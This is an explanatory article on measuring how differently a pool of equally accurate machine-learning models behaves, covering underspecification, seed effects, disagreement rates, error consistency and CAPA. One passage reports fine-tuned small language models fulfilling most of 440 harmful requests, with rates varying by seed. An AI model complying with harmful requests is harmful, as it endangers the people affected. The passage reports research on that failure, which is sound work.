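# Measuring how functionally diverse a pool of candidate models is

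## What a candidate pool is and what it means for its models to behave differently

The functional diversity of a set of machine-learning models is how much their outputs differ on a specified set of inputs. It matters in practice when a developer has trained several models for one task, finds that they score about equally well, and has to pick one or combine them.

Suppose the task is to label photographs "cow" or "camel", and in every available photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. Training yields two classifiers, one that responds to the animal and one that responds to the ground behind it. On photographs like these, both give the correct label. On a photograph of a cow in the desert, the first outputs "cow" and the second "camel". Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this case to motivate a method for training models that disagree. They note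 that a single labeled photograph of a desert cow is enough to determine which classifier is right. More photographs of cows on grass would not help, because both classifiers label those correctly.

Real classifiers are less clear-cut than this pair, but they do use the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated foregrounds from backgrounds in photographs of nine broad classes. Models trained on backgrounds alone labeled roughly 40 to 50 percent of images correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Models trained on whole images lost between 6 and 22 percentage points of accuracy when the background came from a random class instead of the matching one. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used images from wildlife cameras at twenty sites. Their classifier got 19 percent of images wrong at sites it had trained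 on and 41 percent at new sites. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the errors to 8 and 20 percent, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so the scenery around the animal is probably only part of the explanation. Neither study compares equally accurate models that differ in how they use the background.

### Pipelines, seeds and pools

A training pipeline is the procedure that turns data into a finished model. It includes the type of model, the training data, the method of fitting the model to the data, and the test the finished model has to pass. For that test, a developer usually keeps a random part of the data out of training and measures held-out accuracy, the share of those examples that the model labels correctly. Because the held-out examples have the same origin as the training examples, this accuracy estimates performance on in-distribution inputs,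 which arise in the same way as the training data. Shifted inputs arise in some other way, for instance from a new camera, a different hospital or a later year.

The pipeline involves several random choices, including the order of the training examples and the starting values of a neural network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so rerunning the pipeline with a new seed gives a new model even if the developer changes nothing else.

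A candidate pool is the set of trained models that a developer will choose one from or combine several of. The simplest pool comes from running one training pipeline several times with different random seeds. Other pools contain models of different types, models trained on different data, or language models from competing companies.

### Underspecification

Reruns can matter because the held-out test does not single out one model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data of the kind it was trained on. Let R(f) be the expected error of model f on in-distribution inputs. The models whose R(f) is close to the minimum form a near-optimal set, which Lee and colleagues write as all f with R(f)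 ≤ ε for some small ε. A pipeline that checks only R has no basis for ranking the models in this set, so the seed or some other incidental choice determines which one it returns.

Having many near-optimal models is harmless if they all behave alike. D'Amour and colleagues stress that it becomes a problem when the models generalize differently to data from another source. Underspecification, in the sense that matters for a pool, means that the models score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data.

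One of the paper's warm-up examples, a standard epidemic model, shows how two models can fit the same data and still behave differently. Let β be the daily transmission rate and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine that difference but not β and D individually. For example, the rate is 0.3 per day both with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and with β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both settings fit the early counts equally well, but the model predicts a peak of about 23 percent of the population infected at once for the five-day infection and about 40 percent for the ten-day infection. The fitting procedure will return one or the other depending on where its search started.

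D'Amour and colleagues use the term "structural failure" for an older and more familiar explanation of why models fail after deployment, which has different consequences for a pool. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicts the label in the training data, so a model that ignored it would score worse on held-out images. One would expect every high-scoring model from such a pipeline to have the same defect, so enlarging the pool does not help. In the cow and camel case, by contrast, ignoring the background does not lower held-out accuracy, so a pool can contain both a sound model and an unsound one with perfect scores.

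If identically trained models disagree on shifted inputs, that shows underspecification, but their agreement is weaker evidence that it is absent. Lee and colleagues argue that ordinary training favors the most salient features, and that this bias persists across the members of an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions one combines). A pool of reruns could therefore consist entirely of background classifiers even though an animal classifier with the same score exists. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own pools, which they describe as a conservative indicator and not an exhaustive search of the near-optimal set.

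*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) distinguishes underspecification from two related terms by the data involved. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose error is below a threshold, regardless of how they behave on shifted data. Predictive multiplicity means that such models make conflicting predictions on in-distribution data. Teney and colleagues reserve underspecification for models that match on in-distribution data but differ on shifted inputs. They conclude that held-out accuracy cannot be used to choose a model for shifted data without further assumptions, though they acknowledge that some earlier work suggests otherwise.

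### Why anyone measures diversity

Candidate models are expensive to produce. One of D'Amour and colleagues' pools took fifty complete training runs of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. If the fifty models are near-copies, the developer has paid for fifty runs but effectively has one model, and even a very good selection test can't find a meaningfully better one in the pool.

Taking a majority vote among copies of one model doesn't improve accuracy either. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no task and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they always err together, the majority is right 80 percent of the time.

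Commercial language models make more similar errors than their different makers would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some overlap above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also larger for pairs of more accurate models, so a pool built from the best available systems may be less diverse than one built from weaker ones. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models, compared with a typical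 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, shows how shared errors can hurt a majority vote. A vote of fifteen models reached 84.3 percent accuracy and the best single model reached 90.5 percent, although at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's low accuracy to shared errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Giving weak models the same weight as the best one also lowers the vote's accuracy, so the gap doesn't measure overlap alone.

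Some evidence suggests that variety in a pool helps. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) examined how much weight a trained combining rule gave to each of fifteen models. The weights rose with the independence of a model's errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relation to its individual accuracy (−0.08). With so few models, a correlation of that size is only suggestive. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) adapts several copies of an image classifier to incoming unlabeled data. In a test with skewed class frequencies, keeping several copies improved accuracy by 0.47 percent over a single-model method for one of the two networks, and pushing the copies to differ from one another raised the gain to 0.99 percent.

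Diversity has no value on its own. Adding a model that guesses at random would increase disagreement without improving the pool. The measurements make sense for candidates that have already passed the same accuracy test.

### Different weights, different representations, different outputs

"These two models are different" can mean three things, and only one of them concerns function.

Models from separate training runs nearly always have different weights, but this is very little evidence that they behave differently. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes a network's list of weights without changing the function it computes. Rescaling does the same in networks whose units output max(0, z), the common "ReLU" type. For example, a unit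 that computes 3 · max(0, 2x) has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3. Multiplying the incoming weight by ten and dividing the outgoing one by ten gives 0.3 · max(0, 20x), which is the same function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) therefore calls the space of weights an imperfect proxy for the space of functions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) found that small image classifiers sampled from the neighborhood of a single training run could be far apart in weights and still predict almost alike, while runs from separate random starts disagreed much more.

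Models may also differ in their representations. A representation is the matrix of one layer's activations on a fixed set of inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Representations are closer to behavior than weights are, but later layers can still cancel a difference in representation or introduce a difference in output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that in two-layer linear networks, different hidden representations can produce the same function and the same representations can support different functions.

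Finally, the models may give different outputs for the same input. This functional difference is the sense that matters for selection and voting, because both operate on the models' outputs. For classifiers, the output is usually the predicted label, but one can also compare the predicted probabilities, since two models may both predict "cow" when one gives it 51 percent and the other 99 percent.

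We can't tell why two models behave differently just from the fact that they do. Lee and colleagues give an extreme example in which a second model always outputs the opposite label to a given two-class model. The two models disagree on every input, even though they rely on exactly the same features.

### What one can measure, and on which inputs

This leads to three kinds of measure. Disagreement measures count how often models predict different labels for the same inputs. They require only the predictions, plus correct labels to determine which model was right. Representational measures score how similar two models' activations are. They require access to each model's internals, which companies that offer a model only as an online service generally do not give. Challenge sets are labeled inputs built so that models relying on different features give different answers, such as photos of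 cows in deserts. Someone has to suspect the feature beforehand, then collect and label the examples.

All three depend on the inputs. For outputs, Lee and colleagues make this explicit by treating two functions f and g as equivalent on a dataset D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. On a dataset of ordinary photographs, the animal classifier and the background classifier are equivalent, so a pool made up of the two has a diversity of zero. Adding one photograph of a cow in a desert makes them no longer equivalent. If the dataset contains only cows in deserts and camels in meadows, they disagree on every photograph. These results describe the same pool on different datasets, and none of them is the pool's one true diversity.

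Disagreement in measured pools also changes with the test set. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models, which differed only in seed, disagreed on 16 percent of images from ImageNet, the photograph collection they had trained on, and on 51 percent of images from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Part of that rise comes from accuracy falling from 76 to 26 percent, because models that are often wrong have more ways to differ. Two models that are both almost perfect on a set must agree on almost all of it, whatever features they use.

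High agreement on one set of inputs is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another. In their survey of similarity measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that high agreement may only mean the inputs were easy to classify, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify functional differences. They add that a high similarity score between models' representations on one set of inputs does not necessarily hold for the models in general.

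## Choosing the models and the inputs to measure on

A diversity score depends on decisions made before any measurement: what the pool is for, which models belong in it, which inputs to run them on, and how large a difference must be to count.

### Picking one model or voting among several

Suppose two pools, each with three models, are tested on ten questions. In the first pool, the best model gets all ten right and the other two fail on the same four. Picking the best model gives ten correct answers, but a majority vote gives six. In the second pool, each model fails on three questions and no two fail on the same one, so the best model gives seven correct answers and the vote gives ten. A developer who plans to pick one model needs a pool with at least one good model and a test that can find it, while a developer who plans to use a vote needs models that rarely fail on the same questions.

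Pools of the second kind seem to be uncommon among language models. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) found that a vote of three models beat the group's best member in only about 10 percent of the possible groups, although every group contained correct answers that its best member had missed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) also tested voting, using several versions of a vision-language model that were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset for one task) to pick the one true statement out of three about a photograph. No vote of three or four versions beat the best single one.

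When a developer picks the model with the best score, that score is partly luck. Hoque and Hossain's best submission got 3.5 percent of test questions wrong, but three copies retrained with new seeds averaged 4.07 percent. A developer should therefore pick the model on one set of labeled inputs and estimate its accuracy on another.

### Screening for accuracy

Models that differ in accuracy must disagree on some inputs. If one model labels 90 percent of the inputs correctly and another labels 70 percent correctly, their predictions differ on at least 20 percent of the inputs, because exactly one of them is right on those. Measuring disagreement in such a pool mostly shows that one model is less accurate than the other.

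Fine-tuning often produces gaps like this. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of thirteen tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85 percent with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across seeds, yet pairs of runs disagreed on 5.2 percent of the questions. On COPA, a two-choice reasoning task, pairs disagreed on 32 percent, but accuracy averaged 73 percent with a standard deviation of 13 points, so some of the disagreement must come from runs that trained badly. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which one of ten fine-tuned RoBERTa models missed every positive example in one dataset. Accuracy for each class is therefore worth checking as well as overall accuracy.

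Measurement error limits how narrow the accuracy band can usefully be. If exactly one of two models is right on 5 percent of 1,000 held-out inputs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about √(0.05/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. A gap of less than about 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. Kim used a wider band, from 40 to 92 percent accuracy, and all 30 models fell within it on the main benchmark. A band that wide excludes broken models but allows large differences in accuracy, which the analysis has to correct for.

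A developer should keep every model inside the band, not only the top few. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about geometric relations between cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities within one region and tested it on questions that mixed two regions. Before fine-tuning, the models' losses (the error that training minimizes) all lay within a 5 percent band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Only 15 models reached 30 percent, and 2 of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, which is about what a random draw would give.

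The screen for candidate models should use only held-out accuracy, because removing models that do badly on shifted inputs would remove the differences being measured.

### Recording what varies between candidates

Two candidates may differ in fine-tuning seed, pretraining seed (the seed of the original, general training), training data or architecture. These differences don't contribute equally to diversity. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with fourteen seeds each. Models that generalized clearly well or clearly badly did so regardless of the fine-tuning seed, and only borderline models were sensitive to it. In that setting, a hundred fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model could easily be less diverse than ten models pretrained separately.

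It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. Yang and Park also fine-tuned ten public versions of Pythia-410M, a small language model, that differ only in pretraining seed. Their accuracy on questions that required combining two learned facts ranged from 30 to 54 percent. But *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grow more alike again late in pretraining, while those of smaller models never do. The pretraining seed may therefore matter less in larger models, at least for ordinary text prediction.

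Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining, so most pools vary the fine-tuning seed, which alone can change behavior. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge whether two objects are identical. For one type of network, most seeds gave nearly 100 percent accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of objects, but one in five did substantially worse; for another type, two in five did. They saw this split in only two of their model configurations.

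Recent work suggests that the fine-tuning seed can change one of a language model's behaviors without changing another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The lowest-scoring run got 36 percent on logic questions, compared with 54 and 56 percent for the others. It also left out the requested answer line in 41 percent of its replies, compared with 10 and 3 percent. All three runs reasoned in Greek equally consistently. Three runs are too few to tell how often such a failure happens.

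Safety behavior also varies between seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small language models on harmless instructions and then gave them 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared three seeds and found somewhat more variation in scores for cognitive biases than in scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Models that match on a general benchmark may therefore differ in the behavior a developer cares about.

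If the record leaves out the seed, readers can easily credit the wrong cause. With Hoque and Hossain's original seed, the error fell from 4.9 percent with 2,000 training examples to 3.5 percent with 2,600, which looked like a benefit of more data. With three new seeds, the average error was between 3.97 and 4.07 percent at every training size.

### Three sets of inputs

The developer can use held-out inputs for the accuracy screen and as a baseline for disagreement. A second set, which can stay unlabeled, should come from the expected deployment, such as recent images from the hospital that will use the classifier. A third set contains challenge inputs, which need labels. It is best to report results on the three sets separately, because an average over them depends mainly on how many inputs of each kind the developer happened to collect.

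Shifted data from another source is a poor substitute for deployment data. Teney and colleagues tested tumor detection on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The model that did best on one set of unfamiliar hospitals was typically not the one that did best on another. However, a small labeled sample of the target data was a good guide to accuracy on the full set. Accuracy on 1 percent of the target images, fewer than 1,000 set aside for this purpose, correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the target set.

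### Inputs that drop out

Comparing models only on inputs where all of them gave a usable answer can bias the result. Kim started with 500 multiple-choice questions and kept the 356 for which a program could extract an answer from all 30 models' replies. Kim counts a pair of models as disagreeing when exactly one of them is right, and by that count disagreement was 0.316 on the dropped questions and 0.178 on the retained ones. It was 0.218 on all 500, so the filter lowered the measured disagreement by almost a fifth. The dropped questions were also harder, with an average accuracy of 66 percent compared with 79 percent on the retained ones.

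The larger the pool, the fewer questions have a readable answer from every model. If each of 30 models independently gives an unreadable answer to 1 percent of the questions, only about 74 percent of the questions (0.99³⁰) will have a readable answer from all of them. Kim at first had readable answers from every model for only 18 of the 500 questions, and reached 356 only by asking again with simpler prompts and more room for the answer.

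One remedy is to compare each group of models on the questions that its members answered. For groups of three, this kept a median of 461 questions and left the direction of Kim's main results unchanged. Another remedy is to treat "no readable answer" as a separate output. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs, the rate of missing answer lines changed with the seed, so discarding those replies would hide a real difference between the models.

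### The noise floor

The noise floor is the amount of disagreement that appears when nothing relevant has changed. An ordinary classifier gives the same label every time it is given the same image, so its floor on repeated testing is zero. Language models usually draw their answers at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can give different answers to the same input.

Suppose a model answers a question with "cow" 90 percent of the time and "camel" 10 percent of the time. Two answers from this model differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. Two different models with the same probabilities would also disagree 18 percent of the time, although they behave identically. Let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities that two models give answer k. The models disagree with probability 1 − Σ pₖqₖ, and the first disagrees with itself with probability 1 − Σ pₖ². Subtracting the average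 of their self-disagreements from their disagreement with each other leaves ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)², which is zero only if the probabilities match. Estimating this takes at least two answers per question from each model.

Sampling more answers per question reduces only part of the noise in a score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into prediction noise, which comes from the model's random answers, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over K independent answers divides the prediction variance by K but does not change the data variance. In comparisons between models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so repeated sampling helped considerably. Wang advises against relying on a fixed random seed or a low temperature (which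 makes answers less random), since this works only as long as the model stays exactly the same.

Retraining needs a separate noise floor, which is how much results change from retraining alone. *LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a method for selecting answers in question answering, gives a small example. Retraining with the same seed moved the average score by 0.0010, while changing the seed that groups and orders the training questions gave a standard deviation of 0.0054. The 0.0010 figure is rough because it comes from a single rerun.

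To claim that different data or architectures make models behave differently, one has to show more disagreement than changing the seed alone produces. Hoque and Hossain's models disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 test questions when only the seed differed. If two of their models trained on different data disagreed on 25 questions, that would not be evidence that the data had an effect, because 25 is within the range for seeds alone.

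### How many inputs and how many models

The standard error of a disagreement rate d measured on n independently drawn inputs is √(d(1 − d)/n). A rate of 5 percent on 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 3.6 to 6.4 percent. Halving the error takes 4,000 inputs. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare differences. If two models disagree on one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no input on which they disagree.

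Extra inputs can't make up for too few models. If one training run in ten generalizes differently, ten runs will miss that type with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. It takes 29 runs to reduce this chance below 5 percent. Yang and Park found 15 good models in 278. At that rate, ten runs would include no good model 57 percent of the time.

Error bars computed over inputs do not cover the variation between seeds. With Hoque and Hossain's original seed, going from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples lowered the error by 1.0 percentage point, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.0. The interval excludes zero, but the improvement disappeared with new seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. They calculated that detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two training recipes with 90 percent power would take about 11 runs of each, and a difference of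 3.2 points about 40, which in both cases was more than they could run.

Ten models form 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. A confidence interval for the whole pool requires resampling models as well as inputs.

### Searching for models that reruns miss

Even a large pool gives only a lower bound on the diversity a pipeline could produce, because reruns may keep returning the same kind of model. Teney and colleagues developed a way to search for other kinds by training several models at once on the same data, with two penalties added to the usual loss.

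The first penalty uses each model's input gradient, a vector that gives how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For two models with gradients u and v at the same input, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them, (u·v)²/((u·u)(v·v)). It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, which means that, to a first approximation, the models respond to different changes in the input. This penalty alone is too easy to satisfy, because an image has thousands of pixels and models can get perpendicular gradients by each reacting to a few pixels that never vary in isolation in real images.

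The second penalty closes this loophole. Teney and colleagues first use unlabeled images to learn an approximation of how natural images vary. They then penalize the part of each gradient that points outside this range of variation.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label in the training data. Ordinary training produced models that used only one of the pictures, a handwritten digit. These models scored 99.8 percent when the digit determined the label and about 50 percent, no better than guessing, when another picture did. With the two penalties and a further round of fine-tuning, a set of eight models included one that did well for each picture. The best scores averaged 84.8 percent, close to the 85.5 percent from training directly on each test condition. With only the first penalty, the best scores averaged 71.9 percent, even with 1,024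 models to choose from.

On Camelyon17, researchers kept a trained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. Changing the seed made almost no difference, and accuracy at the test hospitals stayed at 68.4 percent. With both penalties, the best of twelve classifiers averaged 81.6 percent, and the spread was wider than among complete networks trained from different seeds. These scores depend on being able to identify the best model using labels from the test hospitals.

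Models from such a search must pass the same accuracy screen as the rest of the pool. They show what kinds of models the training data allow, but not how often the unmodified pipeline would return one like them. The search raises the lower bound but doesn't establish an upper bound, because its results depend on the unlabeled images and on the number of models trained together.

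## Counting how often models disagree, and correcting for accuracy

The disagreement rate of two models is the share of inputs on which they predict different labels. For models f and g and inputs x₁ to x_N, it is

D = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)) / N

If two classifiers label 130 of 1,000 photographs differently, their disagreement rate, D, is 13 percent. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that D is also called "churn" or "jitter". Calculating D doesn't require knowing the correct labels, but its value depends heavily on how accurate the two models are.

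### Right and wrong answers for a pair

When the correct labels are known, every input falls into one of four cells. The percentages below are for an invented pair of models that each answer 90 percent of 1,000 four-option questions correctly.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | a = 84% | b = 6% |
| First model wrong | c = 6% | d = 4% |

The split-error rate, the share of inputs on which exactly one model is right, is b + c, or 12 percent. The double-fault rate, the share on which both are wrong, is d, or 4 percent.

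The split-error rate counts only the questions that exactly one model gets right. The disagreement rate also counts questions where the models pick different wrong answers, so it can be higher. If this pair picked different wrong answers on 1 percent of the questions, its disagreement rate would be 12 + 1 = 13 percent. In a task with only two labels, each question has only one wrong answer, so the two rates are equal.

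The table also ties both error rates to accuracy. The first model's accuracy is a + b and the second's is a + c, so their mean is a + (b + c)/2. Because the four cells add up to 1,

1 − mean accuracy = d + (b + c)/2

Both models are wrong in a double fault, but only one is wrong in a split error, so one minus the mean accuracy equals the double-fault rate plus half the split-error rate. Here that is 4 + 6 = 10 percent.

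The split-error rate can therefore never exceed twice the pair's average error rate, so two models that average 95 percent accuracy can have split errors on at most 10 percent of inputs. If all pairs in a pool have the same mean accuracy, the double-fault rate falls by one point for every two points the split-error rate rises. The two rates then contain the same information, so reporting them as independent evidence would count it twice.

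### A ceiling on what choosing can gain

The difference between the two accuracies is (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c. This can't be larger than b + c, which in turn can't be larger than the disagreement rate:

|accuracy of f − accuracy of g| ≤ D

The bound holds on any set of inputs, even if the correct labels are unknown, because it is true whatever those labels are.

Suppose two models disagree on 200 of 10,000 unlabeled deployment images, or 2 percent. Even if one model is right on all 200 and the other on none, choosing the better one improves accuracy on the 10,000 images by only 2 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the most it could improve accuracy on deployment images in general is about 2.3 points. If that gain is too small to matter, the developer doesn't need to label any images. Otherwise, labeling the 200 is enough to find out which model is more accurate on the sample,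 because both models give the same answers on the other 9,800.

The disagreement rate limits how far the models' average accuracies on the measured inputs can differ, but a low overall rate can hide a large difference in one group. If all 200 disagreements came from a clinic that supplied 400 of the images, the disagreement rate for that clinic would be 50 percent, and the models' accuracies there could differ by as much as 50 points. It is therefore worth calculating the rate separately for each group that matters. The limit also treats all errors as equally serious, although some, such as a missed tumor, are worse than others.

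A similar bound applies to majority voting among three models. The vote can overrule the best model only when the other two agree on a different answer. If the vote defaults to the best model's answer when all three differ, its accuracy can exceed the best model's by at most the smaller of the best model's disagreement rates with the other two.

Models can disagree often and still have similar accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned models disagreed on BoolQ but had almost the same accuracy, because they got different questions wrong in nearly equal numbers.

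### Why raw rates mislead

In a second invented pair, each model answers only 60 percent of the 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 400 questions, exactly one is right on 400, and both are wrong on 200. They choose different wrong answers on 120 of those 200, which brings the disagreement rate to 52 percent. That is four times the first pair's rate, but the second pair isn't necessarily four times as diverse.

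Fort and colleagues derived how much two models would disagree if their answers were unrelated apart from both tending to be right. Let p and q be the accuracies and C the number of possible labels, and suppose each model picks among the wrong labels at random. The expected disagreement is

D₀ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms are the expected split errors. The last is the chance that both models are wrong and choose different wrong labels. D₀ is 18.7 percent for the 90 percent pair and 58.7 percent for the 60 percent pair. Both pairs disagree less than unrelated models would, and the shortfall is proportionally larger for the more accurate pair.

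Fort and colleagues also considered the opposite extreme, a copy of a model with some of its answers changed at random. If the original is 90 percent accurate on a task with ten labels, changing about 11 percent of the copy's answers lowers its accuracy to 80 percent. The copy then disagrees with the original on about 11 percent of inputs, although it has learned nothing new.

### Dividing by the error rate

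The simplest correction, which Fort and colleagues used, divides the disagreement rate by the error rate of one of the models. The first pair scores 13/10 = 1.3 and the second scores 52/40 = 1.3, so on this measure the two pairs are equally diverse.

Fort and colleagues found that even image classifiers trained from separate random starts disagreed less than the formula for unrelated models predicts.

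If the two models differ in accuracy, the result depends on which model's error rate goes in the denominator. With error rates of 10 and 20 percent and a disagreement rate of 15 percent, the score is either 1.5 or 0.75. Klabunde and colleagues describe a symmetric alternative that measures where the observed disagreement rate falls between its lowest and highest possible values. The lowest is the difference between the two error rates, and the highest is their sum, capped at 100 percent. Two models with 90 and 70 percent accuracy must disagree on between 20 and 40 percent of inputs. If they disagree on 24 percent, the score is (24 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.2, because the gap in accuracy accounts for 20 of the 24 percentage points.

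Neither version fully removes the effect of accuracy. Two unrelated models would score 18.7/10 = 1.87 at 90 percent accuracy and 58.7/40 = 1.47 at 60 percent. A score of 1.3 is therefore well below the chance level for the accurate pair but only slightly below it for the weaker pair.

### Agreement on errors beyond chance

Another approach starts from chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is a statistic from the social sciences for how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to whether each answer is right or wrong and named the result error consistency. It takes three steps:

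1. Find the observed overlap, the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. This is one minus the split-error rate, or 0.88 for the first pair.
2. Find the overlap expected from independent models with the same accuracies, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For the first pair this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.
3. Divide the excess by the largest possible excess: (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

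A kappa of zero means that errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and a positive kappa means that they coincide more often. For the second pair, kappa is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.17. By this measure, the accurate pair's errors are more alike, even though both pairs have the same score after division by the error rate.

The models' accuracies limit which values between −1 and 1 kappa can take. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time, the lowest possible kappa is about −0.11, which occurs when they never fail on the same input. If one model has 90 percent accuracy and the other 70 percent, kappa can't exceed 0.41, even if the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger one. When two models differ in accuracy, the weaker one may therefore repeat nearly all of the stronger one's errors even though kappa is only moderate.

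Kappa also needs error bars. Geirhos and colleagues warn that a widely used formula for its confidence interval is wrong. They instead simulate many pairs of independent models with the observed accuracies and look at the range of kappas. For two models that are each 90 percent accurate on 1,000 inputs, chance alone produces kappas from about −0.06 to 0.06.

A kappa above this range shows that errors coincide, but not why. Suppose half of the inputs are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each model is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the other. Both models are then 90 percent accurate, and their kappa is 0.11, even though all they share is lower accuracy on the same half of the inputs. It is therefore safer to compare kappas between pairs tested on the same inputs than to interpret a single value.

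Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of sixteen image classifiers and of people on pictures altered to differ from the training data. Errors overlapped more between classifiers than between people. The highest kappa, 0.79, was between two networks of different design, one with 121 layers and one with 18. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people averaged 0.33. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 0.07 with people but scored 0.71 with a network modeled on the primate visual system. A pool of models with different architectures can therefore still make similar errors.

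Some libraries calculate Cohen's kappa on the predicted labels themselves, estimating chance agreement from how often each model uses each label. If two models each flag 5 percent of scans as diseased, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent, so a disagreement rate of 5 percent gives a kappa of 0.47. This version is useful when one label is rare and can be calculated without knowing the correct labels, but it does not adjust for accuracy.

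### Counting which wrong answer

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure, CAPA, that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and can also use the models' probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is the average over questions of

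Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. This is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The expected agreement is m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)/(C − 1) when every question has C options. The final score is again the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess.

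If the developer has only the models' chosen answers, each chosen answer is assigned a probability of 1. The first pair then agrees on 87 percent of the questions, chance agreement is 81.3 percent, and the score is 0.30. The second pair scores 0.11. In this form, CAPA equals 1 − D/D₀, where D₀ is the disagreement that Fort and colleagues' formula gives for unrelated models.

When the score is computed from full probabilities, it can be low even for identical models. Suppose a model assigns 90 percent probability to the correct option on every four-option question and divides the other 10 percent equally among the rest. Its observed agreement with itself is 81.3 percent, exactly the value expected by chance, so its score is zero. The same noise makes a language model disagree with itself, so each model's score against itself is the baseline here too.

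CAPA also assumes that an independent model's errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two unrelated models will both choose it and get a positive score.

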